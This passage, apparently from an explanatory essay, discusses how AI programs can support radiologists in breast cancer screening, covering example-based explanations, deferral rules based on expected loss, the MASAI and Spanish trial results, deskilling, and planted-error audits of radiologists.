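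Doctors wanted this help mainly where guidelines leave room for judgement, and some wanted to see it only after forming their own impression. For the radiologist, a useful cue might be that such a patch is unusual in a breast this dense. That would give her a reason to look again but leave the conclusion to her.

### Showing typical past cases

A program might also help by showing the radiologist suitable earlier cases to compare with the patch. In 2014 Been Kim, Cynthia Rudin and Julie Shah developed the Bayesian Case Model to provide such cases, citing Klein's work on recognition-primed decisions as one reason for it. The method sorts data into groups, chooses one real case to represent each group, and picks out the features that matter most in it. For example, it might represent a group of recipes with an actual chilli recipe and mark beans and chilli powder as important.

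In a test of the method, people assigned recipes to groups from the ingredients alone. They were right about 86 per cent of the time when a typical recipe represented each group, and about 71 per cent when they saw a list of common ingredients produced by an older method. This suggests that typical cases help people understand how a program has grouped things, but the test did not measure whether they help an expert notice when the program is wrong.

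For the faint patch, a program could show four earlier mammograms with similar patches and their biopsy results, perhaps three of normal tissue and one of cancer. The radiologist would have to recognise which of them the new patch most resembles, and she could use details that neither she nor the program's designers can put into words, much as grandmasters learned AlphaZero's concepts from examples. But the program chooses the examples, and if it matches scans by a shortcut, such as the type of scanner, the four may be irrelevant even though they look alike. She also shouldn't infer a one-in-four chance of cancer, because four chosen cases are a poor guide to how common cancer is among such patches.

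Experiments on showing examples have given conflicting results. Examples helped people more than information about features did in an experiment by Chen and colleagues, but highlighting part of the image worked better in one by Prinster and colleagues on chest X-rays. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that Chen's display contained several examples and showed whether the AI had been right about each, while Prinster's showed only one similar X-ray. If this explains the difference, a single matching scan would be little use to the radiologist, and she would need to see several with their outcomes. Nobody has yet confirmed that explanation by varying the number of examples within one experiment.

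### Dividing the cases

All of these designs take up the radiologist's time on every scan. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the work as reading hundreds of images a week, most of them without any sign of cancer. A hospital could instead let the program decide where it is reliable and pass the other scans to a radiologist, which is known as deferral. The program should defer when

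radiologist's expected loss + cost of her time < program's expected loss

Expected loss is the harm of each possible mistake multiplied by its probability. Suppose, using invented figures, that recalling a healthy woman counts as a loss of 1 and missing a cancer as a loss of 50. The program estimates the chance of cancer and chooses whichever action has the lower expected loss. The hospital knows from past records how often radiologists make each mistake on scans of a given kind.

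| | Clear scan | Faint patch | Obvious lump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of cancer | 0.01% | 2% | 60% |
| Program's best action | clear | recall | recall |
| Program's expected loss | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Share of cancers the radiologist misses | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| Share of healthy women she recalls | 2% | 30% | 70% |
| Radiologist's expected loss | 0.022 | 0.49 | 1.78 |
| Who decides | program | radiologist | program |

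If the program recalls the woman with the faint patch, its expected loss is 0.98 × 1 = 0.98. If it clears her, the expected loss is 0.02 × 50 = 1, so the two options are almost equally bad. The radiologist's expected loss is 0.02 × 0.2 × 50 for missed cancers plus 0.98 × 0.3 × 1 for needless recalls, or about 0.49. The program should pass the scan to the radiologist unless her time is worth more than the reduction in expected loss.

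The program should defer an uncertain case only when the radiologist's expected loss is lower than its own. If radiologists missed 60 per cent of the cancers among uncertain patches and recalled half of the healthy women, their expected loss would be 1.09. The program should then keep the case, because its expected loss would be lower.

The rule requires good estimates of how well radiologists perform on each kind of scan, and these estimates will become outdated. Once the hospital divides the scans this way, radiologists no longer read the easy ones, so the hospital stops learning how well they would do on them. Radiologists also lose the routine cases that their pattern recognition depends on.

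The program's scores may also change when it is updated. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of the same commercial software on mammograms. The older version gave its highest risk score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers found by screening, and the newer version gave it to 93.5 per cent. A hospital that divides scans by score should check its cut-off scores again after every update.

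### The MASAI trial

A Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), tested a cautious version of this division (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to screening with AI or to Sweden's standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of scans received each score. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

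The program could also mark suspicious places on scans with a score of 8 or more. The marks were off at first, and the radiologists were told to turn them on only at the end of the reading. However, they could see the risk score from the start, so the procedure only partly let them judge the scan before seeing the program's output. They were also told to recall any woman whose scan was in the top 1 per cent for risk, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

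*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, January 2026) reported the final results, which cover interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last screening.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
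| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled but without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, an increase of 29 per cent (margin of error 9 to 51 per cent). The number of readings fell by 44 per cent, and false alarms hardly changed. Radiologists may have spent longer on each reading with AI, so the saving in time could be smaller than 44 per cent.

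The result for interval cancers is less certain. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", and the AI group had 12 per cent fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, but the margin of error runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The trial was designed to show that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20 per cent, and it met that goal. The AI group also had fewer large and aggressive interval cancers, but the researchers present those figures only as descriptive.

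Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, yet only 11 fewer appeared later. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm. Reassuringly, most of the extra cancers were invasive, and there was no increase in the least dangerous grade of cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. But *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

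Radiologists still had a good deal to recognise, because at least one of them read every scan. The program's score mainly determined how much attention they gave it. Two radiologists would have read the scan with the faint patch if it had scored 10, but only one would have read it, with no marks, if it had scored 7. A low score might have made a lone reader less careful, but any such effect was too small to prevent the overall gain.

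MASAI is good evidence for the whole arrangement, but it doesn't show which part helped. The trial had no group in which radiologists used only the marks or only the scores. It also had no group in which the program decided alone, so it cannot show that the radiologists improved on the program. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience of reading screening mammograms, and people who have always worked with AI might do less well.

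A Spanish trial went further and let the program clear low-risk scans without a radiologist reading them. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports that the researchers applied both this method and standard double reading to the same 31,301 women. With AI, the radiologists' workload was 64 per cent lower, and screening found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3. But the AI method also recalled about 15 per cent more women, and the trial could not show that its recall rate was acceptably close to the standard one. In this design, no radiologist would have a chance to recognise the faint patch if the program scored the scan as low risk.

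### Practice and planted errors

Radiologists could keep up their skill by regularly reading scans without AI. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration similarly encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. Scheduled practice is still an untested proposal for doctors who work with AI, because none of the studies of deskilling compared doctors who had it with doctors who did not.

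The colonoscopy studies offer little guidance on whether practice without AI preserves doctors' skill. The Polish doctors had plenty of practice on their days without AI, so if the program caused the fall in their detection rate, that practice did not prevent it. The doctors in the three-year study also had such practice, and they did not get worse.

Practising without AI on current patients could harm them. At the rates in MASAI, screening 1,000 women without AI would find one or two fewer cancers than screening them with it. Practising on old scans with known outcomes avoids this problem and lets the radiologist learn at once whether she was right, which is rare in ordinary screening.

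Old scans could also show how well the radiologist catches the program's mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, which would be fairly easy in mammography. The hospital would take an old scan with a faint patch that turned out to be cancer, give it a low risk score and no marks, and put it among the day's new scans. No patient would be harmed if she cleared it. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, but this tests whether screeners notice a rare object, not whether they can reject a program's wrong answer. Planted-error audits of doctors who work with AI are still only a proposal.

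Such an audit needs many planted errors. If a radiologist catches 8 out of 20, her true rate could be from about 19 to 64 per cent. With 40 out of 100, the range narrows to about 30 to 50 per cent. But a radiologist who reads 5,000 scans a year would normally see only about 32 cancers at the rate in MASAI's AI group. Planting another 100 would quadruple that number, and she might search harder than usual because she had come to expect them. A department of 16 radiologists could plant about six errors in each person's scans and combine the results. This would disturb their work much less, but it would measure only the department's overall catch rate and could not identify a radiologist who was missing most of the errors.
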